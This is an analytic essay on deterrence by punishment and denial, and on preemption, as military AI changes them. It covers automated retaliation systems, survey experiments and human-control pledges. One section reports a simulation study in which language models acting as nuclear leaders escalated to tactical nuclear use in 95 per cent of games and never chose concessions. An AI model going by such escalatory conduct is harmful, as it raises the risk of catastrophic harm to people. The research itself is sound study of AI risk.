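# Deterrence by Punishment, Deterrence by Denial and Preemption in the Age of Military AI

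## What deterrence is and which military uses of AI it concerns

Deterrence is the attempt to influence what an opponent expects to gain and lose from an action, so that the opponent decides against it. The practice is ancient, but the theory mostly dates from after 1945, when strategists had to ask what purpose atomic bombs could serve if their owners hoped never to use them. Scholars later applied the theory to conventional war, terrorism and cyberspace, and are now applying it to artificial intelligence (AI), software that learns and makes decisions in ways that imitate human intelligence.

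A state that fears an attack can threaten to retaliate, which is deterrence by punishment. It can make the attack likely to fail, which is deterrence by denial. Or it can give up on deterrence and strike first, which is preemption. AI now affects all three because armed forces use it to search satellite images, steer drones, advise commanders and break into networks.

### Denial, punishment and defence

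Glenn Snyder, an American political scientist, distinguished denial from punishment in a 1959 Princeton monograph and developed the theory in *Deterrence and Defense* (1961). The pressing case at the time was Western Europe, where NATO's ground forces were much weaker than the Soviet Union's and the United States relied on a nuclear threat to compensate. According to Yamashita's *Glenn Snyder's Deterrence Theory and NATO's Deterrence Strategy during the Cold War*, Snyder used "denial" to mean the ability to stop an enemy from taking territory and "punishment" to mean the threat of nuclear retaliation.

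Later definitions do not tie denial or punishment to particular weapons. Nuclear Policy 101 (2025), a set of teaching materials, describes denial as convincing an adversary that its attack will not succeed at anything near an acceptable cost, and punishment as threatening it with unacceptable harm after it attacks. Under these definitions, a defender could threaten a cyberattack on a power grid as punishment or use cheap drones for denial.

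Snyder saw a trade-off between punishment and denial. An attacker will usually think nuclear punishment fairly improbable, because the punisher would invite the same in return, but the damage would be enormous and hard to estimate. Resistance by a defending army is close to certain, but it does the attacker less damage, and the attacker can work out roughly how much in advance. Snyder conceded that the line between punishment and denial is never "absolutely sharp". An army that halts an invasion also punishes the attacker, in a sense, by killing many of its soldiers.

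Snyder distinguishes deterrence from defence, though the same weapons often serve both purposes. Deterrence works on an enemy's intentions, while defence reduces the enemy's capability to do damage. A minefield may deter if everyone knows about it, but a secret one can only defend. The economist Thomas Schelling drew a similar contrast in *The Diplomacy of Violence*, the opening chapter of *Arms and Influence* (1966), between brute force, which succeeds when it is used, and the power to hurt, which works best when held in reserve.

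### Threats and assurances

A threat deters only if the opponent believes it. McCallion (2025), in *Grand Strategy*, divides this credibility into capability and will, and will is usually harder to show. Schelling wrote in *The Art of Commitment* that nobody doubted American troops would defend California, but that he had heard Frenchmen doubt those troops would defend France. A state has to do more to convince opponents that it will fight for another country's territory than for its own.

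Making a threat credible often means giving up options. An army that burns the bridge behind it cannot retreat, so an advancing enemy must expect it to fight even if it would rather not. The American garrison in West Berlin served a similar purpose, because the Soviets could not have moved against the city without harming Americans. A threat can also work when carrying it out would hurt the one who makes it at least as much as the opponent. Schelling pointed out that people who walk into a busy street against the lights do stop trucks, though a collision would hurt them more than the truck.

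A threat deters only if it comes with what strategists call reassurance, which means convincing the opponent that it will not be attacked or punished if it holds back. Someone who is told "One more step and I shoot" has no reason to stop if he expects to be shot either way.

Schelling also coined the word compellence, for the use of threats or force to make an opponent do something, or stop something it has already begun. He illustrated the difference from deterrence with two cars. To deter you from driving on, I can park across your path and wait indefinitely, leaving you to decide whether to collide. To compel you to move out of my way, I have to drive at you so fast that only you can prevent the crash. Compellence therefore needs a deadline, and often the harm has to start before the other side complies. The side making the threat must also specify how far the opponent has to retreat,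 because an opponent told to go back, unlike one told to stay put, otherwise has to guess how much is enough. Complying is also more embarrassing than quietly not attacking, because it is visible.

Soldiers and officials still confuse these terms. *Coercion Theory* (2020) describes a draft US joint publication that used "compellence" for what Schelling had called brute force. Telling a rival not to start a weapons programme is deterrence, while telling it to shut down one that is already running is compellence. A government that mistakes compellence for deterrence will probably underestimate how hard the task is.

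### A simple model

Much of this fits into one inequality. An opponent attacks if

pG − qC > S

where p is the chance that the attack succeeds, G is the gain from success, q is the chance of punishment, C is the cost of that punishment and S is the value of holding back. The reasoning behind it is ordinary expected value. As Schaub explains in *When Is Deterrence Necessary?* (2009), the adversary weights the possible results of defiance and of compliance by their probability, and a deterrent threat works when it pushes the value of defiance below that of compliance.

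If G = 100, C = 80, p = 0.6, q = 0.5 and S = 10, the attacker's expected gain is 60 and its expected loss from punishment is 40. The attack is therefore worth 20, which is more than S, so the attacker goes ahead. The defender can reverse this decision by changing any one of three numbers.

| What the defender changes | pG − qC | S | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60 − 40 = 20 | 10 | Attack |
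| Denial: p falls to 0.4 | 40 − 40 = 0 | 10 | No attack |
| Punishment: q rises to 0.7 | 60 − 56 = 4 | 10 | No attack |
| Reassurance: S rises to 25 | 60 − 40 = 20 | 25 | No attack |

The tipping points are p = 0.5, q = 0.625 and S = 20. Threatening a worse punishment would also deter the opponent once C passes 100, but Snyder's trade-off is that the opponent may think a worse punishment is less likely. If C doubles to 160 and q halves to 0.25, the expected cost is still 40, so the threat deters no better than before.

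American planners used the same methods in the joint operating concept that Schaub discusses, which told commanders to deny benefits, impose costs and encourage restraint. Schaub adds that writers on deterrence have not thought through the benefits of restraint very well. These benefits might include calmer relations, praise for being reasonable, or a tangible reward from the states that wanted to prevent the attack.

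In Alexander George's formula, which Yamashita uses, deterrence is likely to hold when the chance of retaliation times the harm it would do exceeds the chance of no retaliation times the benefit of attacking. If the harm is 80 and the benefit is 100, the chance of retaliation must be above roughly 0.56. This formula assumes that the attacker gets the benefit only if nobody retaliates. In the inequality above, an attacker can win and still be punished, so denial and punishment can be considered separately.

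### What the arithmetic leaves out

Deterrence depends on the attacker's own estimates of what an attack would bring, and the defender has to guess them. Schaub gives examples of guessing wrong in both directions. In 1950 the US Secretary of State, Dean Acheson, gave a speech that left South Korea outside America's defensive perimeter. In July 1990 the American ambassador in Baghdad failed to convey to Saddam Hussein that the United States would fight for Kuwait if necessary. An invasion followed each time. Nikita Khrushchev made the opposite mistake in 1962, when he set off a nuclear crisis by putting missiles in Cuba to deter an American attempt at regime change that he believed was coming.

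Domestic politics is missing too. A leader may start a conflict abroad mainly to hold a government together at home, and Schaub argues that deterrence theory has never properly accounted for this. One can include the leader's political survival in G and S, but then a threat against the country's army or economy may not affect the quantities that drive the decision.

Stakes also differ from one opponent to the next. The National Institute for Public Policy (2025) argues for "tailoring" deterrence because religion, ideology, culture, goals and attitudes to risk can all change how a government weighs the same threat. Japan's leaders went to war with the United States in 1941 although they recognised that American war potential was seven or eight times their own and hoped at best for a negotiated peace. In the model's terms, S had fallen so low for them that a poor gamble looked better than waiting.

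The inequality also treats an attack as a single yes-or-no decision, but an opponent can choose a smaller attack. Schelling called this approach "salami tactics" and illustrated it with a child who, told not to go in the water, dangles its feet, then stands up, then wades. Suppose a limited land grab would gain 30, with a 90 per cent chance of success and a 10 per cent risk of the full punishment of 80. Its expected value is 27 − 8 = 19, almost as much as that of the original attack, so a threat meant to prevent a war does little to deter the land grab.

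The arithmetic also applies only when someone makes a decision. The American operating concept covers deliberate choices and excludes automatic responses and accidents. Schelling wanted strategists to plan for more than the cool-headed enemy, and to ask what would deter a "nervous, hot-headed, frightened, desperate decision" at the peak of a crisis, perhaps after a false alarm. The inequality is reasonably useful for tracking which factor a policy is meant to change, but it is a poor way to predict wars.

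### Striking first, and surviving a first strike

Preemption means striking first in the belief that an enemy attack is imminent. Prevention means striking first when no attack is imminent, to stop a rival from becoming stronger later. Both remove the opponent's capability by force and leave it no choice, so neither is itself deterrence. The threat of either can deter, though. For example, a government that expects a rival to bomb a reactor before it is finished may decide not to start building.

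Fear of a first strike can also undo deterrence. Schelling observed that an enemy who believes an attack is coming anyway has more reason to attack, and to do it sooner. In the inequality, this fear lowers S, the value of holding back, which can drop below zero. In the earlier case, denial had cut the value of attacking to zero, which was enough to deter the opponent while holding back was worth 10. If the opponent now expects to be attacked if it holds back, and S falls to −30, attacking is the better choice even though its value is still zero.

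*Insights from 'The Strategy of Conflict'*, a summary of an earlier book by Schelling, illustrates the danger with two gunslingers. Whoever shoots first probably lives, so each has to shoot as soon as she suspects that the other might, or that the other suspects her. Nuclear states escape this danger if they have a second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after a nuclear attack. When each side can destroy the other even after being hit first, a condition called mutual assured destruction (MAD), neither gains anything by striking first.

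HSToday's *Understanding Success vs Ambiguity in Applying Deterrence Theory* traces MAD to strategic nuclear weapons, a credible second-strike capability and the absence of any fielded defence. The absence of defences matters because a defence that could stop a weakened retaliation would restore the advantage of striking first. In 1959 Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Delicate Balance of Terror* criticised the then popular theory of "minimum deterrence", which held that 500 hydrogen bombs that could devastate the Soviet Union were enough, whatever the Soviets had. But deterrence depends on how many bombs would survive an attack and get through, which may be far fewer than the arsenal holds.

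Counterforce means attacking an enemy's weapons and command systems, above all its nuclear forces. In June 1962, Robert McNamara, the US Secretary of Defense, argued that the main target should be the enemy's military forces rather than its civilians. Counterforce is more humane than attacking cities, but it threatens the second-strike capability on which MAD rests. A state that fears losing its missiles on the ground is under pressure to use them early.

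War is still possible even when MAD is secure. Neither side dares to start an all-out nuclear exchange, so each is freer to provoke the other or fight at lower levels of violence. Robert Jervis described this as the stability-instability paradox, developing an argument by Snyder that Yamashita quotes.

### Which military AI

Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, follows the political scientist Michael Horowitz in comparing AI to electricity, because it is a general-purpose technology that goes into other things rather than a single weapon. She sorts its present and near-term military uses into four groups.

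- Intelligence analysis: collecting and sifting large volumes of data, such as satellite images or intercepted messages.
- Decision support: offering recommendations, modelling scenarios and testing plans, up to the point where commanders delegate decisions to AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own.
- Weapons: drones that can manoeuvre, evade countermeasures and close in on a target autonomously, and potentially parts of nuclear forces and their command systems.
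- Cyber operations: finding and exploiting weaknesses in an adversary's networks, or finding and repairing them in one's own.

Davis (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence on the Battlefield*, had earlier sorted military uses of AI by consequence instead, separating those that matter on the battlefield from those that could shift the balance between great powers. The same type of tool can fall into either group. Project Maven, a Pentagon programme for analysing surveillance data, began by helping to find Islamic State fighters. Similar software used to find mobile missile launchers can affect whether a second-strike capability survives. A tool's effect on deterrence therefore depends much more on its target than on its type.

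Lonergan then distinguishes two roles for AI. It may be the object of deterrence, when one state wants to stop another from building or using it, or a means of deterrence, when a state uses it to deter attacks of any sort.

Where AI is the object of deterrence, the aim can be to deter its development or its use, and Lonergan thinks development is much harder to deter. A government can't easily forbid a future "superintelligent" system whose characteristics it cannot describe, and it has no reliable indicator that a rival is about to build one. If everybody expects the winner to gain an enormous advantage, the gain G may also be too large for any plausible punishment to outweigh. She does see one option, which is to threaten what AI development depends on, such as data centres, their power supply and access to advanced chips. Proposals for mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) build on that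 vulnerability. Under MAIM, rivals would deter a bid for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage it. Some of what is called deterrence in this debate is really compellence, because the leading projects are already running and would have to be stopped.

Deterrence looks more feasible for particular military uses of AI than for military AI in general. Lonergan notes that great powers have mostly failed to deter malicious cyber activity in general but have done better at deterring specific attacks in specific circumstances, and she expects military AI to follow the same pattern. The analogy is reasonable, but it also suggests a shared difficulty in judging intent. If nobody can tell why an AI system did what it did, it is hard to say whether its owner deliberately crossed a line. The party to be deterred may also be a private company with its own interests, because companies are doing most of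 the inventing.

Using autonomous and very fast AI systems for deterrence may make punishment more believable, because the systems are hard to thwart. But Lonergan argues that they can also ruin reassurance if an opponent doubts that anyone could call them off. Suppose an automated system raises q from 0.5 to 0.7, which was enough to deter in the table above, but the opponent now fears that the system may strike it even if it does not attack, and S falls from 10 to 0. The attack is worth 4, which is more than 0, so the opponent attacks despite the stronger threat. It is unknown whether real systems change q and S by anything like these amounts, and Lonergan presents her points as propositions for others to test.

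She is more hopeful about information. Better estimates of what an adversary has and wants should reduce the misperceptions that cause deterrence to fail, provided the algorithms are reliable and their data are not badly biased.

### Other countries, other concepts

The terms used so far are Western and mostly American. Osinga and Sweijs (2021) write in *Deterrence in the 21st Century* that Russian and Chinese ideas of deterrence look "dramatically different" from Western ones, and that the difference could cause serious misunderstandings. The book covers the two countries in chapters by Dmitry Adamsky and Dean Cheng.

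In Schelling's scheme, deterrence has failed if the other side has already used force, but Russian "strategic deterrence" is a continuous activity in peace and war. Zatsepina (2025), in *Waltzing into uncertainty*, cites the Russian defence ministry's encyclopaedia, which defines it as a coordinated system of forceful and non-forceful measures to keep an opponent from military action that could do damage on a strategic scale. The 2014 military doctrine widened the concept to include precision-guided conventional weapons and information operations alongside nuclear arms. In this sense, a limited strike in the middle of a war can count as deterrence, though a Western reader would see it as escalation. Lonergan reports a difficulty over the technology itself between the United States and China, which have struggled to agree on what human control of an AI-enabled weapon means.

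Zatsepina worries that each state will build its own assumptions into its software. An American system might then quickly misinterpret a Russian action meant as a warning as the start of a larger attack, for reasons its operators could not easily inspect. This could happen even if both states' systems worked exactly as designed. Her analysis is conceptual, and she makes no claim about how far Russia has put AI into its nuclear decision-making.

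## Deterrence by punishment when machines advise or retaliate

A threat of punishment needs capability, will and reassurance. It also needs communication, because the opponent has to know what would trigger the punishment. AI can help meet some of these conditions while undermining others, and the trade-off is sharpest when nobody can call off the retaliation.

### Capability, and how to show it

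AI's most visible contribution to punishment so far is to the speed and scale of conventional strikes. In the first four weeks of the 2026 war with Iran, American forces struck more than 10,000 targets, according to AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026), and AI helped American and Israeli forces keep track of possible targets and assign strikes to them. A state that can do this can threaten a higher cost, C in the inequality above, and impose it sooner. But the number of strikes does not show how much AI added, because air forces bombed on a large scale long before they had it. The heavy bombing also did not settle the war quickly. For months, Iran kept trying to fire hidden missiles and drones before American drones found them.

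Nuclear weapons have always been destructive enough to punish an attacker, but a defender may have no way to order their use after an enemy has struck first. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, expect automation to help by processing warnings faster and getting launch orders through damaged communications. (AI may also make the defender's weapons easier to find, which is a separate problem.) Short warning times also give a government that fears losing its chance to respond a reason to speed up its response. AI Frontiers puts the traditional window for verifying an incoming strike and choosing a response at 15 to 30 minutes, and estimates that hypersonic glide weapons, which manoeuvre around sensors, cut it to under ten minutes.

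Showing an AI capability to an opponent is harder than having one. States with good satellites can count ships and missile silos, but they can't judge the quality of targeting software that way. AI Frontiers points out that even accurate benchmarks would not reveal how a system performs in battle, and that no government will disclose what its military AI can really do. A state may therefore have a formidable means of retaliation that deters nobody because its opponents don't know about it. Secrecy can also lead opponents to overestimate a state's capabilities. In the 1950s many Americans believed that the Soviet Union was ahead in bombers and then in missiles, but neither the "bomber gap" nor the "missile gap" existed. An overrated state gains some extra deterrence, but its rival may also build up arms in response to the imagined threat.

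The opponent must also know which actions will trigger retaliation. Horowitz and colleagues distinguish accidental escalation, in which a state does something it did not intend, from inadvertent escalation, in which it acts on purpose without realising that it has crossed the other side's red line. Machine learning makes inadvertent escalation more likely if the threshold for retaliation is encoded in a model that even its owner cannot inspect. A simple published rule, such as "we retaliate against any missile launch", avoids this problem, but it also shows the opponent how far it can safely go, so salami tactics work well against it.

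### Giving up the choice

Will is the hardest condition to meet when both sides have nuclear weapons, because carrying out the threat could destroy the defender too. Schelling's answer was to give up the option of backing down, as an army does when it burns the bridge behind it. In the game of chicken, two drivers head for each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who throws the steering wheel out of the window should win if the other driver sees this and can still swerve. Schelling also described a milder threat, the "threat that leaves something to chance", in which a state only raises the risk that a crisis will get out of control.

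*Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) applies this reasoning to computers. Leaders can already tie their hands by making threats in public, putting missiles on hair-trigger alert or letting junior commanders launch, but a person still has to decide to fire and may refuse. The paper quotes the political scientist Dan Reiter, who wrote that a computer "is untroubled if an action is genocidal or suicidal". A computer takes into account whether launching is suicidal only if somebody programs it to.

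A commitment to automatic retaliation is never quite complete, because people have to build the system, switch it on and decide whether it has an override. If leaders keep an override, the opponent can hope that they will use it, which makes the threat less believable. If they remove it, nobody can stop a launch that begins by mistake. I don't think better software gets a government out of this dilemma, since removing the override makes the threat both more believable and more dangerous.

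The Soviet Union came closest to automating retaliation with Perimeter, also known as Dead Hand, a system it deployed during the Cold War that may still exist in some form. Once someone activated it, Perimeter monitored radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors for signs of a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it detected one, it checked whether its communications link to the leadership still worked. If the link had failed, it treated the leaders as dead and passed launch authority to a lower-ranking official in a protected bunker.

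Perimeter therefore left the last decision to a person, and it solved a different problem from Schelling's. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) describes its purpose as defensive, because it was meant to guarantee retaliation even if an American first strike killed the Soviet leadership. Few people would have doubted the Soviet will to retaliate after such an attack, but they might have doubted that anyone could still give the order. A leader who trusts a system like this also has less reason to fire on an unconfirmed warning, because waiting no longer risks losing the chance to respond. The American writers Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin have argued that the United States needs its own dead hand to deter nuclear attacks.

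Horowitz and colleagues argue that the states most tempted to automate are those that fear for their second-strike capability. In a hypothetical example, a state with a 95 per cent chance of retaliating after a first strike can gain at most 5 percentage points from automation, while a state with a 40 per cent chance could gain up to 60 and may accept a much higher risk of accidents in return. A state with vulnerable forces may well have poor warning systems too, so the states most tempted to automate could also have the least reliable data.

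They also suggest that a regime that fears a coup might automate its nuclear forces so that a few trusted people can control them, and that a state might threaten to automate simply to gain an advantage over a rival. In 2019 they thought machine learning was too immature for nuclear operations, and were mostly concerned with older systems that follow hand-written rules. Their argument about temptation doesn't depend on the type of software, but it rests on incentives and on very few historical cases.

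### Testing automated threats on voters and politicians

No state has openly used an automated launch system to coerce another, so Schwartz and Horowitz tested such threats with survey experiments in the United Kingdom. Respondents read a scenario in which Russia invades Estonia in 2030 and Vladimir Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at NATO targets in the UK and elsewhere in Europe if NATO uses missiles or strike aircraft against his forces in Estonia. In one version, Putin would decide for himself whether to fire. In the other, Russian AI would launch automatically if early-warning systems detected a NATO missile launch or the deployment of strike aircraft. In both versions, British and American intelligence agencies confirm that Putin has given the order.

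The researchers then measured the threat's credibility by asking how likely Russia was to use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed the line. To measure whether the threat works, they also asked whether the UK should join in crossing it. Each person in the two public samples read only one version, while the Members of Parliament (MPs) read both in random order, which gets more information from a small sample. The second public survey dropped a sentence stating that a computer would make the final decision, because a real system might have an override.

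| Sample | Belief that Russia would launch | Willingness to back down | Fear of a mistaken launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 members of the public, September 2023 | 12.3 points higher | Higher | Over 13 points higher |
| About 1,060 members of the public, February 2024 | Higher | No significant difference | Higher |
| 117 MPs, October 2024 | About 39% in both versions | Support for defying Putin about 9 points lower | No significant difference |

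The table shows the effect of the automated threat relative to the threat that Putin controls. In the first survey, 20 per cent of respondents strongly opposed defying the automated threat, compared with 10.9 per cent for the threat Putin controls. Even so, between 42 and 47 per cent supported defying Putin, so opinion remained divided under both threats.

In their August article, Schwartz and Horowitz write that automated threats were more credible and made respondents more willing to back down. Both effects are clear only in the first public sample. The MPs became less willing to defy Putin but didn't think a launch was any more likely. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs may have felt less sure of their estimate of the risk when a computer was in charge, since nobody can bargain with it, and preferred to avoid the worst outcome. Alternatively, an unprecedented automated threat might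 have given them a better excuse to voters for backing down. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

In the scenario, intelligence agencies also confirm that the system is on, which removes a large practical difficulty. A real opponent might suspect a bluff. If it saw a 50% chance that the system was active, a 12-point gain in credibility would shrink to about 6 points. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that a state could make its claim more believable by demonstrating the system, or by announcing it publicly and repeating the claim in private. They found no significant increase in support for military spending or in opposition to nuclear disarmament, so automation may have fewer political drawbacks for the threatening state than they had expected.

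### Credibility against accidents

Fear of a mistaken launch lowers S, as in the earlier example of an automated system, and a small addition to the inequality shows by how much. Let a be the chance, in the opponent's eyes, that the system will strike even if the opponent holds back. The value of holding back then falls from S to S − aC, and the opponent attacks if

pG − qC > S − aC, which is the same as pG − S > (q − a)C.

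Deterrence depends only on the difference between q and a, which must exceed 0.625 with the numbers used earlier. An automated system that raises q to 0.7 therefore deters an opponent who sees no risk of accident, but not one who puts that risk at 0.1, because the difference is then only 0.6.

In the first British sample, q rose by 12.3 points and a rose by slightly more, so by this reasoning the automated threat should have worked no better than the ordinary one. Yet respondents were more willing to back down. One likely reason is that backing down may end the crisis, after which Russia could switch the system off. Fear of an accident is then another reason to give way. A country living under a permanently active system cannot remove the risk by backing down, and may instead look for ways to hack or destroy the system.

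The risk of an accidental launch depends heavily on what triggers it. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system falsely indicated an incoming American strike. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged it a computer error and did not report it up the chain of command. Perimeter would probably not have reacted to that false alarm, because it required signs of an explosion and a dead link to the leadership. The imaginary Russian system in the survey is far more sensitive because it launches when it detects missiles or aircraft. A state that wants to deter conventional intervention needs this sort of trigger, so the offensive use of automation is also the most vulnerable to false alarms.

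Keeping an officer like Petrov in place helps only if that officer is willing to disagree with the machine. Horowitz and colleagues warn of automation bias, the tendency to defer to an automated system over one's own judgement. Speed also makes errors harder to catch. In the "flash crash" of 2010, automated trading wiped about a trillion dollars off the stock market within minutes. The market recovered, but the destruction of a city in a mistaken strike would be permanent.

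The risk of a mistaken launch also accumulates for as long as the system is active, while the extra credibility would matter only in the few crises when an opponent seriously considered attacking. If a permanently active system had a one in a thousand chance of a mistaken launch each year, the risk over 30 years would be about 3 per cent. Nobody knows the true rate, and there is no record of nuclear wars on which to train or test such a system. For a state whose second strike is already secure, the risk seems to outweigh the benefit at almost any plausible rate.

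### Promises of human control

The United States and China have both promised to keep people in charge of nuclear launches. In October 2024 the Biden administration issued a national security memorandum that, according to GZERO Media, prohibited using AI to bypass existing launch protocols. China was slower to commit. In September 2024 it declined to sign a non-binding text on human control agreed at a summit in Seoul (Fortune, *China refuses to sign agreement to ban AI from controlling nuclear weapons*, 2024).

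The position changed in Lima on 16 November 2024, when Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision" to use nuclear weapons, according to the White House, quoted in The Star's *Biden, Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control nuclear weapons* (2024). Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said neither country had been about to hand control to AI. Section 1638 of the US defence authorisation act for the 2025 fiscal year also calls for a human in the loop.

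Donald Trump and Xi have since gone further in some respects. At a Washington summit in September 2026, they agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. They met again in Shenzhen in November, and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent afterwards described an understanding that military AI decisions should involve humans (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Bessent said that superintelligence "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions", according to the fuller remarks quoted in *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI* (Faisal, 2026).

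The agreement between Trump and Xi covers much more than nuclear launch, but it is vaguer than the Lima statement, and neither side has explained how it will work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). Russia is the more worrying gap because, as Schwartz and Horowitz observe, it has made no public commitment to human control of nuclear weapons, while the United States, China, the United Kingdom and France have all made some commitment. Trump, Xi and Putin did declare on 19 November 2026 that a nuclear war "must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, but Renshaw and Hunnicutt (2026), in *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, report no timetable and no arms-control commitments.

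A state that promises human control gives up the extra credibility of automation to better reassure other states. How much the promise reassures them is debatable, because they cannot easily check what the state's launch software does. The wording is also loose enough that a state could argue a system like Perimeter complies, since an official in a bunker makes the final decision. AI Frontiers argues that little was at stake in the Lima agreement because neither leader would ever have considered letting AI decide. A promise that is easy to make can still be useful if it makes a later reversal more embarrassing. Chatham House's *Xi and Trump won’t discuss China’s growing nuclear arsenal* (2026) argues for reaffirming the commitment and adding talks on how to handle AI errors.

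### Whether threats deter an AI adviser

Even when a human controls a launch, that person can ask an AI system for advice. If automated retaliation is credible because computers are indifferent to destruction, an AI adviser may be hard to deter for the same reason.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had language models play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers, loosely based on the early Cold War. The models were OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for 21 games and 329 turns in total.

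On every turn, each model assessed the situation, forecast the opponent's move, and chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. Both sides moved at the same time. Their 30 options, adapted from the strategist Herman Kahn's "escalation ladder", ranged from complete surrender through sanctions and conventional war to a nuclear attack on cities. Simulated accidents sometimes pushed a nuclear-level action one to three steps higher, and only the side that had the accident was told it was unintended.

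Tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for military targets, were used in 95 per cent of the games, and 76 per cent reached strategic nuclear threats, such as a threat to destroy major cities. Models reached all-out strategic nuclear war only three times. Gemini chose it once, and accidents twice pushed GPT-5.2 into it from a lower level of escalation. The 95 per cent figure counts games with any tactical nuclear use, not decisions, although AI Frontiers describes the models as reaching for the nuclear trigger "95% of the time".

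Threats did little to restrain the models. Payne counted 268 nuclear-level actions, from warnings upwards, after which he could observe the opponent's next move. The opponent de-escalated after only 25 per cent of these actions, and after 18 per cent of those at or above the level of tactical nuclear use. The models de-escalated only by using less force. Eight of the 30 options involved some concession, but no model ever chose one, even when it was losing.

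Being believed did not reliably help either. In games without a deadline, opponents trusted GPT-5.2 to do what it said, but it usually said it would hold back, so they escalated and it lost every time. Two copies of Claude found each other's threats highly credible, yet they reached nuclear use by turn 4 and finished by turn 7. Two copies of GPT-5.2 also found each other credible but played 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling. These self-play results come from single games, so they show only that credibility can accompany very different outcomes.

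Much of this behaviour may come from the rules. On each turn, territory shifted towards whichever side had escalated further, roughly in proportion to the gap, and a large enough lead won the game. A model that made a concession would therefore usually lose ground. Some of the instructions also encouraged escalation. In the first-strike scenario, they said that "the side that strikes first will likely survive and dominate" and that failure to act meant certain destruction. This makes S in the inequality terrible from the start, and a person who took the instructions seriously might well strike too. Payne had no human players for comparison, but he cites a 2024 study by Max Lamparth and colleagues in which language models were more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated US-China crisis and very sensitive to how the researchers framed it.

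AI Frontiers objects to the premise of such studies, arguing that political leaders are usually confident in their own judgement and would not give up the most important decision of their lives. In China, only the chairman of the Central Military Commission can authorise a nuclear launch. A study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military found none for nuclear decisions. This is a strong argument against expecting governments to delegate a launch to a chatbot, but a weaker one against the possibility that AI shapes the advice leaders receive, because a leader with only a few minutes to decide has to rely on somebody's summary of what is happening.

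Payne's results are more useful as a test of AI systems than as a forecast of what states will do. The rules alone cannot explain why the models behaved so differently. In the same alliance scenario, play between Claude and Gemini escalated to strategic nuclear threats, while play between two copies of GPT-5.2 never came close. A government that picks an AI adviser may therefore also be picking an attitude to risk, perhaps without knowing it.

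A model that is cautious in one crisis may also not be cautious in another. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one, and its win rate rose from zero to 75 per cent with the deadline. Payne acknowledges that he cannot fully separate the deadline's effect from that of the rest of the scenario, and the deadline games included threats to national survival. Newer models may also behave differently. A better test would put current models and experienced officials through the same crises, including some in which escalation gains nothing.

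## Deterrence by denial with drones, missile defence and resilient systems

Denial depends less on the defender's resolve than punishment does. Attackers can expect a country to try to shoot down missiles heading for its own cities, so they mostly have to judge whether it is able to. Denial lowers the attacker's chance of success, which is p in the earlier inequality.

### Stopping, defeating and absorbing an attack

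A defender can lower p by shooting down or jamming missiles and drones before they reach their targets. AI can pick targets out of radar and camera data, suggest which weapon to use against each, and steer an interceptor in the last seconds of its flight. An opponent that is already attacking quickly learns how well these defences work, because it knows how many weapons it launched and can see roughly what they hit. Before a war, it has to judge them by tests and by how similar systems performed elsewhere.

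A defender can also wait for an attack and then defeat the invading force before it can take or hold ground, which is what Snyder meant by denial. AI may let fewer people control more drones, and may let a drone keep operating after jamming cuts its radio link. An opponent's satellites will reveal little about small drones stored in warehouses, and even less about their software.

Finally, a defender can use dispersed command posts, spare satellites, stocks of parts and repair crews to keep functioning after an attack. Much of cyber defence works this way. AI can reroute power or communications around damage, but an army that relies on a few data centres also gives the enemy new targets. Resilience is the hardest kind of denial to observe from outside because it mostly shows after an attack.

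The effects of these methods multiply. If air defences stop 80 per cent of incoming weapons and repair crews undo half of the remaining damage, only 10 per cent of the attack's potential damage lasts.

### The cost-exchange ratio

A defence that works this year may fail next year if the attacker can add weapons more cheaply than the defender can add interceptors. Strategists measure this with the cost-exchange ratio, the amount one side must spend to offset each dollar the other spends. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) gives an example from the Cold War debate over missile defence. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, the defender must spend $10 for every $1 the attacker spends, so the ratio favours the attacker. If AI-assisted design and production cut the interceptor's cost to $100,000 and the missile's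 cost stays the same, the defender spends 10 cents per dollar and gains the advantage.

The argument for such a fall in price is that aerospace spending goes largely on office work. At Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, two American launch companies, Pimpale finds that research and development takes 28 to 48 per cent of spending and administration another 21 to 22 per cent. A star tracker, which a satellite uses to measure its own orientation, can cost over $100,000, although its parts may cost only a few thousand. Most of the difference covers the cost of development and testing, which is spread over very few units.

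Pimpale expects AI to cut military hardware costs about tenfold by the mid-2030s, less than the hundredfold cut in the example. This would bring a $10 million interceptor down to $1 million, the same price as the missile. Even a tenfold cut would be hard to achieve, because if research and administration became free at the two launch companies, 31 to 51 per cent of the cost would remain, and the total would fall only by a factor of two or three. Production would also have to become three to five times cheaper to reach a tenfold cut, and 31 to 51 times cheaper to reach a hundredfold cut.

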